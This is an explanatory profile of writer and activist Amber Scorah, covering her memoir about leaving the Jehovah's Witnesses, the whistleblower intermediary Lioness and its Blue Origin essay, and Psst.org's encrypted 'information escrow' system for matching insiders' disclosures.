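# Amber Scorah: from "Leaving the Witness" to Psst.org

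## "Leaving the Witness": the story the memoir tells and how it was received

Amber Scorah is a Canadian-born writer and activist in New York. In the 2000s she preached covertly in Shanghai as a Jehovah's Witness, and from 2007 to 2009 she hosted a podcast there, *Dear Amber*. She lost her faith, moved to New York, and described the break in a magazine essay in 2013. After her infant son died in 2015, she campaigned for paid parental leave. Viking published *Leaving the Witness*, her memoir about leaving the faith, in June 2019. From 2020 she helped run Lioness, which brought workers' accounts of their employers to the press. In September 2024 she co-founded Psst.org, a nonprofit that lets technology and government insiders together disclose what they know, and by spring 2026 she was describing herself as co-founder of a new group, Back Channel. Most of her work since 2020 has been with whistleblowers,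 people who disclose wrongdoing or danger inside their organisations to someone able to act on it.

### Jehovah's Witnesses and shunning

Jehovah's Witnesses expect the world to end very soon. As Scorah explained to the radio host Terry Gross in Fresh Air's *I Couldn't Continue On* (2019), they believe that faithful Witnesses will survive Armageddon, God's war against wickedness, and live forever in a paradise on Earth. They expect everyone else to die, with no hell and no second chance. Most of the rules that matter to her story follow from this belief. Because Armageddon might come next week, the religion saw a university degree or a career as a distraction and strongly discouraged both. It also frowned on friendships with outsiders, whom Witnesses call "worldly" people. In The Paris Review's *Eat This Book* (2019), an interview about the meals in her memoir, Scorah said that the Witnesses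 at home would have censured her for the kind of socialising she later did in Shanghai.

That left preaching. For about a century, ordinary members had to report their preaching hours to their congregation's leaders, and the totals helped decide who rose to leadership. Fortune (2023) reported that the denomination ended this requirement for ordinary members in November 2023. Scorah preached far more than they did, as a "pioneer", a member who commits to at least seventy hours a month and pays her own way.

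Jehovah's Witnesses shun, or cut off contact with, anyone who has left or been expelled by the elders, the men who lead a congregation. Even family members take part. In Scorah's time, Witnesses called expulsion "disfellowshipping". A committee of elders heard what the sinner had done and judged whether the repentance was real. If it was not, they announced the expulsion to the congregation without giving a reason, and members could no longer even greet the person. According to RE:ONLINE, a religious-education website, a member who deliberately kept associating with the person could also be expelled.

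Jehovah's Witnesses give a gentler account on their page about former members. They write that they reach out to people who have merely stopped taking part, and that elders try repeatedly to change a sinner's course before removing anyone. They say that normal family life continues when a removed person lives with a believing spouse and young children, and that removal is meant to protect the congregation from a bad influence and move the wrongdoer to change. An earlier version of the page used the words "shunned or disfellowshipped", which the current version replaces with "removed from the congregation".

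The new wording came with a modest change in practice. In *Help for Those Who Are Removed From the Congregation* (2024), a study article for members, Jehovah's Witnesses retired the word "disfellowshipped" and left it to each member's conscience whether to invite a removed person to a meeting and offer a simple greeting there. Members still may not socialise or have long conversations with a removed person, and they may not greet someone who actively promotes apostate teachings. A former member who publishes a critical memoir would very likely fall under that exception.

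Scorah has told several interviewers that apostasy, by which she means believing and then ceasing to believe, is the one sin that God will not forgive, worse than murder. However, this article lists apostasy among the cases where elders must be especially careful before readmitting someone, which implies that they can readmit an apostate, and it describes the unforgivable sin as a hardened attitude rather than a particular kind of act. Her version may well be what she learned in Vancouver decades earlier, and it is safer to read it that way than as a statement of present doctrine.

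Massimo Introvigne, a scholar of religion sympathetic to the Witnesses, complains that the media rely on "apostates", his term for the minority of former members who become militant opponents of the religion they left. Scorah comes close to that description. She told Alnes (2019), in an interview for the magazine Longreads, that researching the book made her "more of an activist". Introvigne's complaint gives some reason to doubt her judgements about motive and harm, but little reason to doubt that shunning happens, since the organisation's own instructions require members to stop keeping company with a removed person. In *You're going to go into some really dark, dark places*, Grendele, Flax and Bapir-Tardy (2023) analysed the accounts of twenty-one people whom the Witnesses had shunned, and found two main themes, the losses and the rebuilding of a self afterwards. The sample is small and,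 again, includes only people who were shunned, but their accounts suggest that Scorah's experience was not an isolated case.

### How belief gave way

Scorah was a third-generation Witness on both sides of her family. She spent her early childhood on the Canadian prairies and moved to Vancouver around the start of secondary school. She told Fresh Air that the organisation's children's books had pictures of boys and girls playing with pandas in paradise, and of fire raining down on children and their parents.

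When she was around eighteen, elders expelled her for sleeping with her boyfriend. Her father died while she was expelled, and she sat in the back row at his funeral. She did not resent this at the time, because she thought she had brought it on herself. His death made her want to return, since only a faithful Witness could hope to see him again after Armageddon. To be reinstated, she had to attend every meeting, where nobody spoke to her, and leave directly afterwards. Shunning brought her back because she still believed, which matters for what came later.

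She returned, kept preaching, and at twenty-two married a fellow Witness, an elder she felt no great passion for. Women could not teach in the congregation or hold authority, so preaching was the only outlet for a restless person. In Vancouver hardly anyone opened the door except Chinese people living near the university. Some were lonely, some wanted to practise their English, and they invited her in. In 2003 she began a Mandarin night class that her congregation offered, according to *Leaving the Witness*, the 2013 Believer essay that became the book. The couple then moved to Taiwan, where their preaching was legal, and on to Shanghai, where it was illegal. A KCRW radio episode, also called *Leaving the Witness*, tells the same story.

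The dates of these moves are uncertain. The Publishers Weekly review of *Leaving the Witness* (2019) dates the couple's move from Vancouver to Taipei to 2005, while the Asian Review of Books review places their arrival in Shanghai in that year, after three years in Taiwan. The second account is hard to reconcile with a Vancouver night class in 2003. The first is possible only if their stay in Taiwan was fairly short, since Scorah was hosting a podcast in Shanghai by 2007.

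Scorah traces the first weakening of her faith to Taiwan, where the only meetings available were in Mandarin and for a long time she could barely follow them. Witnesses call the organisation's talks and magazines "spiritual food", and she told The Paris Review that she had in effect gone on a fast. She came to think that hearing such talk regularly is a large part of what keeps members believing.

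Witnesses in Canada went to five meetings a week and preached in an assigned territory with an assigned partner. In Shanghai they had one weekly meeting, in a secret location, and otherwise organised their own days. They had brought Watchtower literature into the country hidden in socks or gift wrapping. Scorah could not preach door to door, so she struck up conversations around the city, often on the pretext of wanting a language partner. She then spent weeks or months finding out whether each new acquaintance had ties to the Communist Party or the government before she mentioned the Bible. Much of this vetting took place over cheap restaurant meals, and in the process she made her first close friends outside the religion and found them as kind as the people inside it.

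At first the work thrilled her. Her audience had no prejudice against Witnesses and no earlier version of Christianity to compare hers with. In the NPR interview published as Michigan Public's *Leaving The Witness* (2019), she said of seeing someone change their mind, "It's almost like you've won an existential argument". Converting someone from an entirely different background seemed to her to confirm that she had the truth.

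The same conversations later weakened her belief. She was teaching in a language in which she had never absorbed the doctrine, so she had to think about what the sentences meant, and she began to hear them as her students did. The students were too polite to object, but she noticed their expressions change. Some of the doctrine sounded crazy to her. It also began to sound arrogant, because her students' traditions were much older than her religion and, as she told NPR, she was "telling them to just throw that all away for this".

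Missionaries had to support themselves, and expatriate work usually required a degree, which Witnesses seldom had. According to the Asian Review of Books, Scorah used a fake degree that nobody checked. She got a job at ChinesePod, a start-up that taught Mandarin by podcast, and eventually developed and hosted *Dear Amber*, a guide to life in China. One of her first tasks was to moderate the site's forum, where she began writing every day to a listener in California whom she calls Jonathan. She told him her religion, and he later told her that the Witnesses had already been his fifth favourite cult. He also confronted her with material about the Witnesses that they had not published themselves, which she says would not have occurred to her to do.

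She met him on a trip to North America, and they began an affair. In *Starting Over*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Katie Gaddini (2019) identifies the flight back to Shanghai as the moment of freefall, when Scorah knew her old life was over but had no idea how to end it. Scorah has described the affair as close to a demolition. A missionary married to an elder could not drift away unnoticed, and she feared that without a clean break the congregation would draw her back in.

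By Scorah's account, her doubts made her exclusion permanent, rather than the affair or the end of her marriage. She told Fresh Air that the elders would probably have expelled her for leaving her husband, but that she could have clawed her way back, as she had in her teens. The congregation cast her out, she says, once her doubts had reached another person. The Believer essay opens with two elders questioning her at a Starbucks on Nanjing Road about things she had said to Jean, a young teacher who had been her first Bible student. Scorah admitted that she had explained certain things to Jean and that Jean was confused.

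It is hard to say which of these causes mattered most. Scorah herself credits China, and told NPR she was certain that she would otherwise still be a Witness. She also says that her doubts began before Jonathan, though he made her face them. But her husband lived through the same years in Taiwan and Shanghai, with just as few meetings, and he stayed in the religion and shunned her, so distance and a new language cannot have been enough by themselves. She also had a daily correspondent who was free to argue with her, and perhaps a temperament that could not keep up a pretence. She told Alnes that other Witnesses she knew had doubts too, including a couple who appear in the book. She explained that some doubters stay and say nothing because they do not want to lose their families.

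Scorah moved to New York in her early thirties, knowing nobody, with no degree and still half afraid of Armageddon. When she confessed this fear to a therapist, he or she laughed. She enrolled at the City University of New York in 2010 and later became an editor at Scholastic. Six years after losing her religion, she gave her first birthday party.

Scorah is the only source for nearly all the private events in this story, including the elders' hearings, the conversations with Jean and Jonathan, the affair and the meeting at Starbucks. Reviewers retold these scenes without checking them, and checking would be difficult because she gives only first names for most people and doesn't name her husband. Her 2013 essay and 2019 interviews agree on the main points, which lends some support, but they also come from her. The public parts are better supported. The podcast existed, and the organisation's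 own publications confirm the rules on expulsion and contact.

### The reviews

Most critics liked the book, and several singled out the undercover preaching. Kirkus Reviews found the Shanghai years the most fascinating part and the account of how Witnesses live and operate eye-opening. The Asian Review of Books took a similar view, comparing the missionaries' methods to those of CIA agents, and found no particular fault. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the book in March 2019 before its release, called it an "impressive debut" and praised its candour and its humour about how much Scorah had changed.

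In the New York Times Book Review, C. E. Morgan found the tale "highly readable and warm" despite its extremity, and liked its plucky humour. This comes from an extract that the publisher used for publicity, reproduced on NetGalley's page for *Leaving the Witness*, so any criticisms in the review would probably have been left out.

The Kirkus reviewer had one minor complaint, that Scorah strays, though rarely, too heavy-handedly into "salacious tell-all territory". Scorah told Alnes that the book was not an exposé and not particularly salacious, and that she had tried to be harder on herself than on others. Alnes agreed with her.

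Gaddini, a sociologist who studies evangelical women, had deeper objections. She admired Scorah's detailed account of disorientation and the parallel between China's turn away from the Cultural Revolution and Scorah's own departure. But she thought Scorah was in such a hurry to denounce the Witnesses as a cult that she ended up condemning all religion. As a result, in Gaddini's view, the devout younger Scorah seems remote, because the reader never learns what she gained from belonging, and the book passes too easily over the loss of the faith itself.

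This point has some merit, since a reader who cannot feel the pull of the congregation will struggle to understand why intelligent people stay. Scorah has said more about that pull in interviews. She told The Paris Review that the people in her childhood congregation were kind and that it felt safe, though she now regards kindness that depends on staying as a means of control. In Maria Shriver's *Woman Leaves Jehovah's Witness to Find Her Truth*, she defended the word "cult" by saying that the religion "coerces obedience" in a manipulative and sometimes abusive way, but she granted that its message gives many followers hope. The book may also be less single-minded than Gaddini suggests. Katherine Willis Pershey's 2019 review for Christian Century, *A former Jehovah's Witness tells her story*, quotes a line in which Scorah is not entirely sure that the Witnesses are a bad cult.

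Pershey and Gaddini both thought the ending differed from the rest of the book. The last pages concern the death of Scorah's son, and Gaddini felt that the narrator had kept readers at a distance until then. Pershey found the book compulsively readable, almost breathless, but called its reflection "fairly superficial" before the final chapter, which she thought might have come from a different person. The Daily Herald's more admiring review, *Prose is clean and easy to follow in 'Leaving the Witness'*, also rated the final chapter above the rest. Three reviewers noticed this difference, so it is probably real. Scorah had already told the Shanghai story in an essay two years before her son died, and she may have carried some of its style into the book, which would partly explain the difference.

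### What publication cost her, and who wrote to her

Scorah's heaviest losses came when she left the Witnesses, years before she published anything, and her husband, most of her family and nearly all her friends cut her off. She told Alnes that publishing would make her "a brazen apostate" rather than someone who had left quietly, and that this frightened her. She wrote alone in her bedroom for two years and avoided thinking about who would read the book, because picturing her old friends and family with it would have stopped her. By then she had read widely on how controlling groups operate, but she still had moments of wondering whether the Witnesses were right after all.

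Scorah expected angry messages from people who had known her, but none came. She says this is because believers consider her so dangerous that they are afraid to contact her even to complain. She may be right, but the rules on apostates forbid contact anyway, so the silence is little evidence of what any particular Witness thought of the book.

The only letters Scorah received from her old circle came from people she had known as Witnesses, who wrote that they too had left or lost their faith. She has not said how many wrote, but she described the reconnection as like having a missing part of her heart put back. The letters show that some people around her had reached the same conclusion without her knowing, but they don't show how believers received the book, since none of them wrote.

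Scorah wrote the memoir for a woman or teenager in a controlling religion who had doubts and could see no way out. She had no hope that the Witnesses would reform, least of all at a woman's urging, and she was not addressing anyone with the power to change the organisation, so the book is not whistleblowing in the strict sense. The acknowledgements end with a message to her old friends that "it is okay out here". By June 2019 she had also counselled a few people through leaving, and she said they were all doing well. She was considering a master's degree in social work so that she could do this professionally. Experts she contacted while writing the book had told her that few therapists specialise in it.

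## Lioness: helping workers publish what they know about their employers

### The 2015 essay and the parental leave campaign

Scorah says she first saw the need for an organisation like Lioness in 2015. That July her three-month-old son, Karl, died on his first day at an unlicensed day care centre in SoHo, Manhattan. In November she wrote about it for Motherlode, the New York Times's parenting blog. She had asked her employer for two more months of unpaid leave to stay at home with him. According to her account, quoted in The Billfold's *Will This Childcare Nightmare Wake People Up To The Necessity* (2015), the human resources department said it had no system for extending maternity leave and her only option was to quit. But her job provided the family's health insurance, as The New Republic's *My Infant Died in the Care of a Stranger* pointed out.

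Scorah objected that the United States had no national system of paid leave, so parents had to hand over their babies before they were ready. In a passage quoted in The Bump's *A Year After Son's Day Care Death, Parents Are Starting Over*, she wrote that the essay was neither about day-care safety nor an indictment of her employer. Her argument does not depend on whether Karl would have lived if he had stayed at home, which nobody could establish.

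Scorah says her lawyer advised her not to publish. She went ahead, the essay went viral, and reporters sought her out while she was grieving. She has since said she could have used some help with the attention.

With Ali Dodd, an Oklahoman whose infant son had also died in day care, Scorah started a petition asking both presidential candidates to act on paid leave within their first 100 days. The two women introduced themselves as a registered Republican and an unmarried liberal. By August 2016 they had more than 134,000 signatures and were about to take them to the candidates' New York offices (Zimmer, 2016, *Mom Whose Baby Died in SoHo Day Care To Push Trump, Clinton*). Hillary Clinton already supported twelve weeks of paid leave, while Donald Trump had no official position. Trump later proposed six weeks, which Scorah called progress but not enough (Wikipedia, *Amber Scorah*).

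Her biography on the website of Parallel Story, a later project, goes further and says the essay "launched a movement that changed laws". The timing of two measures in New York is consistent with that claim.

The city acted first. On 22 December 2015, five weeks after the essay, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced six weeks of parental leave at full pay for about 20,000 non-union city employees. In January he signed the policy as a personnel order rather than a law. The city funded it by cancelling a small raise and taking two days of holiday from long-serving staff. About 300,000 union employees had to wait for collective bargaining. Scorah called the policy a "commendable step" but too narrow and too short, in remarks that Common Dreams (2015) reprinted. In 2024 the city doubled the leave to twelve weeks, as the New York City Mayor's Office (2024) announced.

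Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the second measure, a state law, on 4 April 2016. According to Goodwin's *New York and California Increase the Minimum Wage* (2016), a law firm's summary, employees would be able to take up to eight weeks of leave at half pay, subject to a cap, from January 2018. Over four years, the leave would lengthen to twelve weeks and the rate of pay would also rise.

Others had campaigned for the state law long before Scorah. Donna Dolan told a congressional hearing that her New York coalition for paid family leave already had more than 100 member organisations (*Testimony by Donna Dolan*, 2008). Nurses rallied for paid family leave in Albany on 3 June 2015, about six weeks before Karl died (New York State Senate, *Photo of the Week*, 2015). A Better Balance, an advocacy group that helped draft the law, called it the result of "ten long years" of fighting (*New York Passes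 Strongest Paid Family Leave in the Nation*, 2016).

So the essay did not start the movement in New York. It may have contributed to the city's policy, since the timing is suggestive and Scorah attended a speech by de Blasio on the subject that February. The city's press release, *Mayor de Blasio Announces Paid Parental Leave for NYC Employees* (2015), quotes more than twenty supporters and does not mention her, but this is weak evidence against her influence because politicians tend to thank officials and allies. It is fairer to say that she joined a long campaign near its end and brought it a large new audience.

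### How Lioness worked

Ariella Steinhorn had done public relations for Uber and other start-ups, where she saw companies use secret settlements to hide bad behaviour. She advertised on LinkedIn for someone to work with, Scorah answered, and they started Lioness in late 2019. Wikipedia gives 2020, but the number of years Steinhorn later said she had spent in this work fits the earlier date. Accounts also differ on whether Scorah was a co-founder. Steinhorn's biographies call her the founder, and Scorah's title was partner and president.

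The two women acted as intermediaries, vetting a source's account and preparing the source before a journalist, lawyer or regulator was involved. Executives have long paid for such help. In *Never Cease, Never Desist*, a late 2021 profile from American University, Steinhorn said she wanted to "democratize PR" for people who felt their employers had muzzled them.

Almost everyone who came to Lioness asked whether their employer could sue them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a current or former worker to reveal specified information. Companies first used NDAs to protect trade secrets and later extended them to cover bad experiences at work. *I work with people considering breaking their NDA to tell a story* (Steinhorn, 2024) cites estimates that NDAs bind 33% to 57% of American workers. The range is wide partly because many NDAs are secret.

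Workers often do not know what their NDAs allow them to say. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* quotes an Insider investigation in which more than two-thirds of the workers who shared their agreements were unsure. The handbook also says that NDAs do not bind workers on matters "manifestly in the public interest". That claim is unsafe to rely on because the law is not that clear, and Lioness's sources had much more to fear as a result. The exceptions that Steinhorn lists are narrower. They cover sexual assault, sexual harassment and discrimination, so they would do little for someone worried about an unsafe product. Ifeoma Ozoma, who broke her own NDA to describe racial discrimination at Pinterest, helped win one of these exceptions, California's Silenced No More Act (Fortune, 2022).

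Sources found Lioness by word of mouth, and some came through their lawyers. They often wrote through encrypted services. Steinhorn and Scorah listened to each source's whole story, corroborated what they could, and picked out the parts that would interest a reporter.

A lawyer then read the NDA. In June 2020 Lioness (2020) announced a partnership with a New York employment firm, White, Hilferty & Albanese, which offered a free review and a half-hour consultation. The lawyer explained what the agreement covered and whether it was balanced, but could not encourage anyone to break it. About one in ten of the people the firm interviewed went on to pursue a case with it, so it had some interest in finding cases.

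Lioness then introduced the worker to a reporter. It explained how interviews work and the difference between speaking on the record and on background, and it stayed involved while the reporter checked the facts. Its first story was a Forbes investigation of a mortgage start-up valued at $4 billion. Lioness put the reporters in touch with many of the nineteen current and former employees they interviewed, who supplied information and documents anonymously.

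Throughout, Lioness prepared people for what might follow publication, including online abuse and a lawsuit. Steinhorn argues that companies seldom sue, because a lawsuit creates a public record that other reporters can search and may bring out more stories. She and White, the lawyer who supervised the free reviews, wrote that many women who broke NDAs in 2018 had not been sued (Steinhorn and White, 2020). The reasoning is plausible, but both worked with people who were thinking of speaking out, and neither counts how often companies sue. Steinhorn mentions one person who was sued, an internet personality who had criticised Kanye West's company Yeezy.

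In September 2021 Lioness also began publishing essays on its own website. The first was an anonymous woman's 3,000-word account of alleged misconduct by a New Age guru in the 1990s. Lioness sold a page of her diary as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership, to raise money for a legal fund for her, itself and future whistleblowers. Publishing on the site gave sources more control over their words but removed a safeguard. At a newspaper, editors with no tie to the source decide whether the evidence is good enough, whereas Lioness both helped the source and judged her account. Lioness describes its essays as fact-checked, however, and says it provides a legal review before publication.

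Lioness did not charge sources, so people who had just lost a job could still use it. It covered its costs by doing ordinary public relations for companies and nonprofits, including Helpr, an app whose makers wanted a California law requiring larger employers to provide backup child care. This work could have created a conflict of interest if a paying client's employee had come forward, although there is no sign that this happened.

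By June 2021 Lioness had worked with more than 100 people and arranged around a dozen stories, including a Fortune article about racism at the cosmetics start-up Glossier and a Business Insider article about children gambling on video game platforms. These figures don't give a success rate, because one story could involve many sources and some people presumably decided not to go public. By the end of the year Lioness put its number of sources in the hundreds.

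Lioness put this experience into the *Media* guide of the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online manual for technology workers. The guide warns readers that whistleblowers can become public figures "whether they like it or not", and that early mistakes can do serious harm. It also tells them to bring evidence, which reporters will ask for because the law holds news publishers to a higher standard than social media platforms.

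### The Blue Origin essay

On 30 September 2021, Lioness published an essay by twenty-one current and former employees of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. Ten weeks earlier, Bezos had flown to the edge of space on New Shepard, the company's reusable rocket, and a second crewed flight was due within two weeks. Only one signatory, Alexandra Abrams, gave her name. She had run employee communications until Blue Origin fired her in 2019, and she had signed an NDA to receive severance pay. She told CBS that thirteen of the twenty-one were engineers or other technical staff.

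Much of Lioness' *Bezos Wants to Create a Better Future in Space* concerns how Blue Origin treated people. The signatories described senior men who demeaned or harassed women, and a culture that punished dissent. They also wrote that managers had put speed ahead of safety, and many said they would not fly on a Blue Origin vehicle. Bartels (2021), in *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin faces scathing criticism of safety and culture*, found the essay short on specifics but picked out three fairly detailed safety claims. The signatories wrote that in 2018 the company had a backlog of more than 1,000 unaddressed problem reports about its engines. They said that in 2019 only a few overworked engineers were responsible for one of New Shepard's subsystems. They also said that staff wrote some of the systems engineering documents after the rocket was already flying, rather than at the design stage, as they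 should have.

Lioness worked on the case without charge. It told Blue Origin in advance that Abrams would speak, and the signatories sent the essay to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. Journalists could also check the essay. Hinchliffe (2021) saw the full list of signatories and spoke to five of them for *Open letter from ex-employees at Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin*. Wattles confirmed in *Blue Origin*, a CNN report, that the chief executive, Bob Smith, had given senior leaders a list of "troublemakers", and corroborated several examples of what female employees called sexist behaviour. CNN also obtained the resignation letter of a senior engineer who left in April 2020 in protest at schedule pressure.

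Blue Origin replied that it had no tolerance for discrimination or harassment, that employees could use an anonymous hotline, and that New Shepard was the "safest space vehicle ever designed or built". It did not answer the specific allegations Fortune and CNN put to it. It said it had dismissed Abrams after repeated warnings over federal export control rules. She denied ever receiving such a warning, and in a letter to her that week the company had instead cited poor performance and a loss of trust in her judgement.

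The FAA said on the day of publication that it was reviewing the safety claims. It closed the review on 10 December without taking action, having found "no specific safety issues", Shepardson reported for Reuters.

The investigators' emails to Abrams suggest that their review was too limited to clear Blue Origin. Wattles, in *FAA says lack of federal whistleblower protections is 'enormous factor'*, quotes them as writing that no technical expert had contacted them or provided specific documentation. They could not investigate in depth and so "could not substantiate the safety concerns". They also could not ask Blue Origin for documents or for interviews with its staff. They had to rely on volunteers, and no federal law protected commercial space employees who reported safety problems, although the law does protect such employees in commercial aviation. The investigators called this lack of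 protection "an enormous factor" in their inability to go further.

Abrams had spent weeks talking to more than a dozen current and former employees about coming forward. One engineer planned to give the FAA an anonymous written statement, then backed out for fear that someone would trace it.

The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether New Shepard was safe. None of the thirteen technical people who signed the essay would describe a particular defect, even to a regulator. A sceptic could say this might mean they had a general unease and no hard evidence, and that Abrams was not an engineer and had reason to resent the company. But the engineer's withdrawal supports the simpler explanation that the signatories were afraid, and the claim about 1,000 problem reports was specific enough for someone with access to the company's records to check. The safety allegations have been neither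 confirmed nor refuted. The claims about sexism and dissent, which an FAA safety review would not have settled, are better supported because CNN corroborated them.

A later accident doesn't settle the safety question either. In September 2022 an engine nozzle failed during a New Shepard flight with nobody aboard. The capsule escaped and landed safely, but the rocket was destroyed. The FAA (2023) traced the failure to higher engine temperatures than the company had expected, and required twenty-one corrective actions, including organisational changes. The essay had warned about engines and culture, but the full report is confidential, and no public evidence links the nozzle failure to the problem reports of 2018.

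The essay had more than 106,000 views by late 2021, and dozens of major outlets covered it. The publicity may also have protected Abrams. Blue Origin demanded that she return nearly $50,000 in severance pay but, according to Steinhorn, never followed up, presumably because suing her would have looked terrible. This is only one case, and Steinhorn worked on it, but it fits her argument about why companies seldom sue.

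The method worked less well on the regulator. Anonymity allowed twenty people to sign, but it left the FAA without a witness who could explain an engine problem. Readers can judge for themselves whether an executive should call a colleague "baby girl", but publicity about an engine problem needs to lead to testimony or documents, because readers can't assess the engine themselves. Lioness could offer its sources advice and sympathetic reporters, but not the legal protection that the investigators thought was missing. Shelton (2021) reported in *Bezos' Blue Origin ethics in question as FAA investigates* that the signatories did ask for broader regulation of the industry.

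### Parallel Story

Scorah's next project, Parallel Story, kept much of this method. Its website offers help with document safety and with deciding whether and how to speak, as well as introductions to journalists, ghostwriting and publication of first-person accounts. The project puts more emphasis on what happens afterwards, with a network of mental health professionals and former whistleblowers to support sources, and public events to keep attention on a story after the first day's news. The site lists two stories as coming soon, one about a parenting guru and one about stolen Ukrainian children.

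The site has no date, and neither Scorah nor Steinhorn seems to have announced when Scorah left Lioness. She was still its president in late 2021. The Parallel Story biography says she had been guiding whistleblowers for four years, which points to late 2023 or 2024 if she was counting from the start of Lioness. By May 2026 Lioness's website named only Steinhorn. Scorah most likely left between 2022 and September 2024, when she co-founded Psst.

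## Psst.org: holding a disclosure until others come forward

Lioness mostly helped people who already had a story and were deciding whether to tell it. With Psst, Scorah and her two co-founders tried to reach people earlier, when they might have only one worrying document and not know whether colleagues had noticed the same thing.

### The founders and their reasons

Scorah founded Psst in September 2024 with Jennifer Gibson and Rebecca Petras. Gibson, an American lawyer based in Britain, had spent ten years at the human rights group Reprieve, where she worked on American drone strikes. She then ran the whistleblower protection programme at the Signals Network, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal and practical support. Petras, a former journalist, had headed operations there. Scorah brought experience in turning what a source knows into an account that a reporter or reader can follow.

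Gibson explains the need for Psst with an example from Meta, which she gave the Columbia Journalism Review for *Whisper Networking* (2025). During the war in Gaza, three insiders had information about how the company was moderating posts. Two were each working with a different journalist, and the third with a civil society group. Each had "a piece of the puzzle", she said, but the story never came out because nobody could put the pieces together. Gibson is the only source for this, and reporters drop stories for many reasons, but her explanation is plausible.

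Petras argued that a handful of whistleblowers could never reveal enough information to hold companies to account, however well their supporters treated them.

Scorah was Psst's director of storytelling, according to AIWI's *Psst*, a directory entry from a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. She helped insiders give their accounts and bring them to the press. She told CJR that Psst approaches a journalist when a story is "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild". The work was similar to what she did at Lioness, except that Psst had lawyers on staff.

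The founders raised seed money from the Silicon Valley Community Fund, a regional charity, and from individual donors whom they declined to name. Keeping these donors secret is slightly awkward for an organisation that wants openness from technology companies, although there is no sign that a donor has influenced a case. According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), by August 2025 Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers who worked free or for a share of any award. In June 2026 Psst's *About US* page still listed Scorah as co-founder and director, alongside Gibson, who had become executive director in February, but it no longer listed Petras.

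### The first-mover problem

Gibson told TIME that if one technology worker is worried about what a company is doing, others probably are too, but "nobody wants to be first". She calls this the first-mover problem, and it keeps insiders who share a concern from learning about one another. Even asking around is dangerous. Any of the colleagues Alexandra Abrams approached about Blue Origin could have told the company. Mark MacGann, who gave the Guardian more than 100,000 records about Uber's lobbying, has said he waited many months for a colleague to step forward before him.

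Gibson thinks companies have since made the problem worse. In *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, she said the technology industry responded to Frances Haugen's leak of Facebook's internal documents by locking down information and watching employees more closely. Fewer people now see the whole of a problem. Those who came to her for help often had important information, but not enough to justify risking their careers.

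Psst offers what it calls "information escrow", holding a disclosure unread or unused until a set condition is met. In a house sale, an escrow agent holds the buyer's money until the seller hands over the property, so neither has to go first and trust the other. For example, an insider can leave a report with Psst on the condition that nobody acts on it until someone else reports the same thing. If nobody does, the employer should never learn that the first report exists.

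Gibson and her colleagues loosely modelled their system on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool that matched reports of sexual assault from college students who identified the same perpetrator. Matching is harder for Psst because two engineers may describe the same fault in different terms, and each description may look like an isolated problem until somebody reads both.

Gibson also believes, based on her own cases, that whistleblowers fare better in groups. The company cannot immediately tell who supplied what, and members have someone to talk to when former colleagues stop speaking to them. Groups may also do better because they start with stronger evidence, which would make the benefit of acting together look larger than it is.

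### Making a deposit

Psst opened the safe, its encrypted online deposit box, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The safe runs in a web browser and uses Hush Line, an open-source tip line.

Before accepting anything, Psst asks whether the visitor is on a work computer, phone or network. If so, the employer may already have logged the visit, and Psst advises leaving the site, clearing the browser's cache and returning on a personal device. A personal phone with the employer's software on it is also unsuitable. Scorah told CJR that many whistleblowers make mistakes "because they didn't realize they were whistleblowers until it was much too late".

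The depositor then describes the concern and chooses what Psst should do with it. One option sends the report to Psst's lawyers immediately for free advice. Another keeps it encrypted unless it matches someone else's. People who may want to act later can instead choose a date-stamped record that nobody else reads. GIJN reported in late 2025 that this private archive was not yet working, but the deposit screens still offered it in August 2026. It may have started working in between, or Psst may have been offering it before it worked.

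Someone who decides to wait for a match can tag the report with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. In 2025 depositors picked these details from drop-down boxes, and Psst's legal team compared the tags by hand. If two reports seemed to match, a lawyer decrypted both to check, then contacted each depositor separately to discuss the legal options. Neither depositor learned the other's identity or read the other's report unless they later agreed to share them.

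Depositors therefore consent in two stages. Before depositing, they accept that a lawyer may open the report if it seems to match another. After a match, they decide whether to work with the other person, act alone or do nothing. The summary on Psst's home page differs slightly, describing decryption as something the depositor chooses after a match. The deposit screens are more detailed and set out the terms that depositors actually accept.

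Anyone who asks for contact must also confirm that they want legal advice. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets lawyers and clients keep what they tell each other out of court, covers requests for legal advice but may not cover a mere tip. Speaking to a lawyer first can also matter because in some cases people in the United States lose their legal protection as whistleblowers if they go to journalists first, according to Hush Line's contact form, *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*.

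If the depositors decide to go public, Psst looks for a reporter who specialises in the subject or is already investigating it. Depositors can stay anonymous, as the vast majority of Psst's clients wish to. Psst does not accept bulk dumps of documents, and AIWI advises people with classified information to look elsewhere. Psst does take on matters that are legal but risky to the public, which include much of what worries people at AI companies.

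TIME described several weaknesses in the arrangement when the safe opened. A lawyer holds the decryption key, so an opponent could sue Psst to get it. Psst would have grounds to refuse under legal privilege, but this protects the key only if the opponent respects the law. A browser-based service is also slightly easier to attack than an app such as Signal, because users must trust both their browser and the server behind the website. Psst moves later conversations to an encrypted app for this reason. Employers can also still retaliate against depositors who speak out.

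Gibson accepts these limits but says the status quo is riskier, because there will not be enough whistleblowers if the public keeps relying on the few people willing to wreck their careers. Her argument is convincing for someone who would otherwise have contacted a reporter from a work laptop, but less so for someone who would otherwise have kept quiet, because a deposit exposes that person to a small new risk.

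### What Harvard prototyped

Under this system, depositors have to trust Psst's lawyers not to look early, and Gibson wanted "to remove me from the process". When the safe opened, she had already sketched a version in which a secure language model would compare the reports. In 2025 Psst also began working with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer there, has described the lab's main answer to this problem, the Rendezvous Protocol.

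The depositor's own device encrypts the report so that only the recipient, in this case Psst, can decrypt it, then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to several servers, which independent organisations would run. A single fragment reveals nothing. The servers can see the report's category, and the Applied Social Media Lab counts two reports as matching if they concern the same company and the same type of issue. Once enough matching reports have arrived, each server releases its fragments to Psst. Psst can rebuild a report only with fragments from a minimum number of servers, called a quorum.

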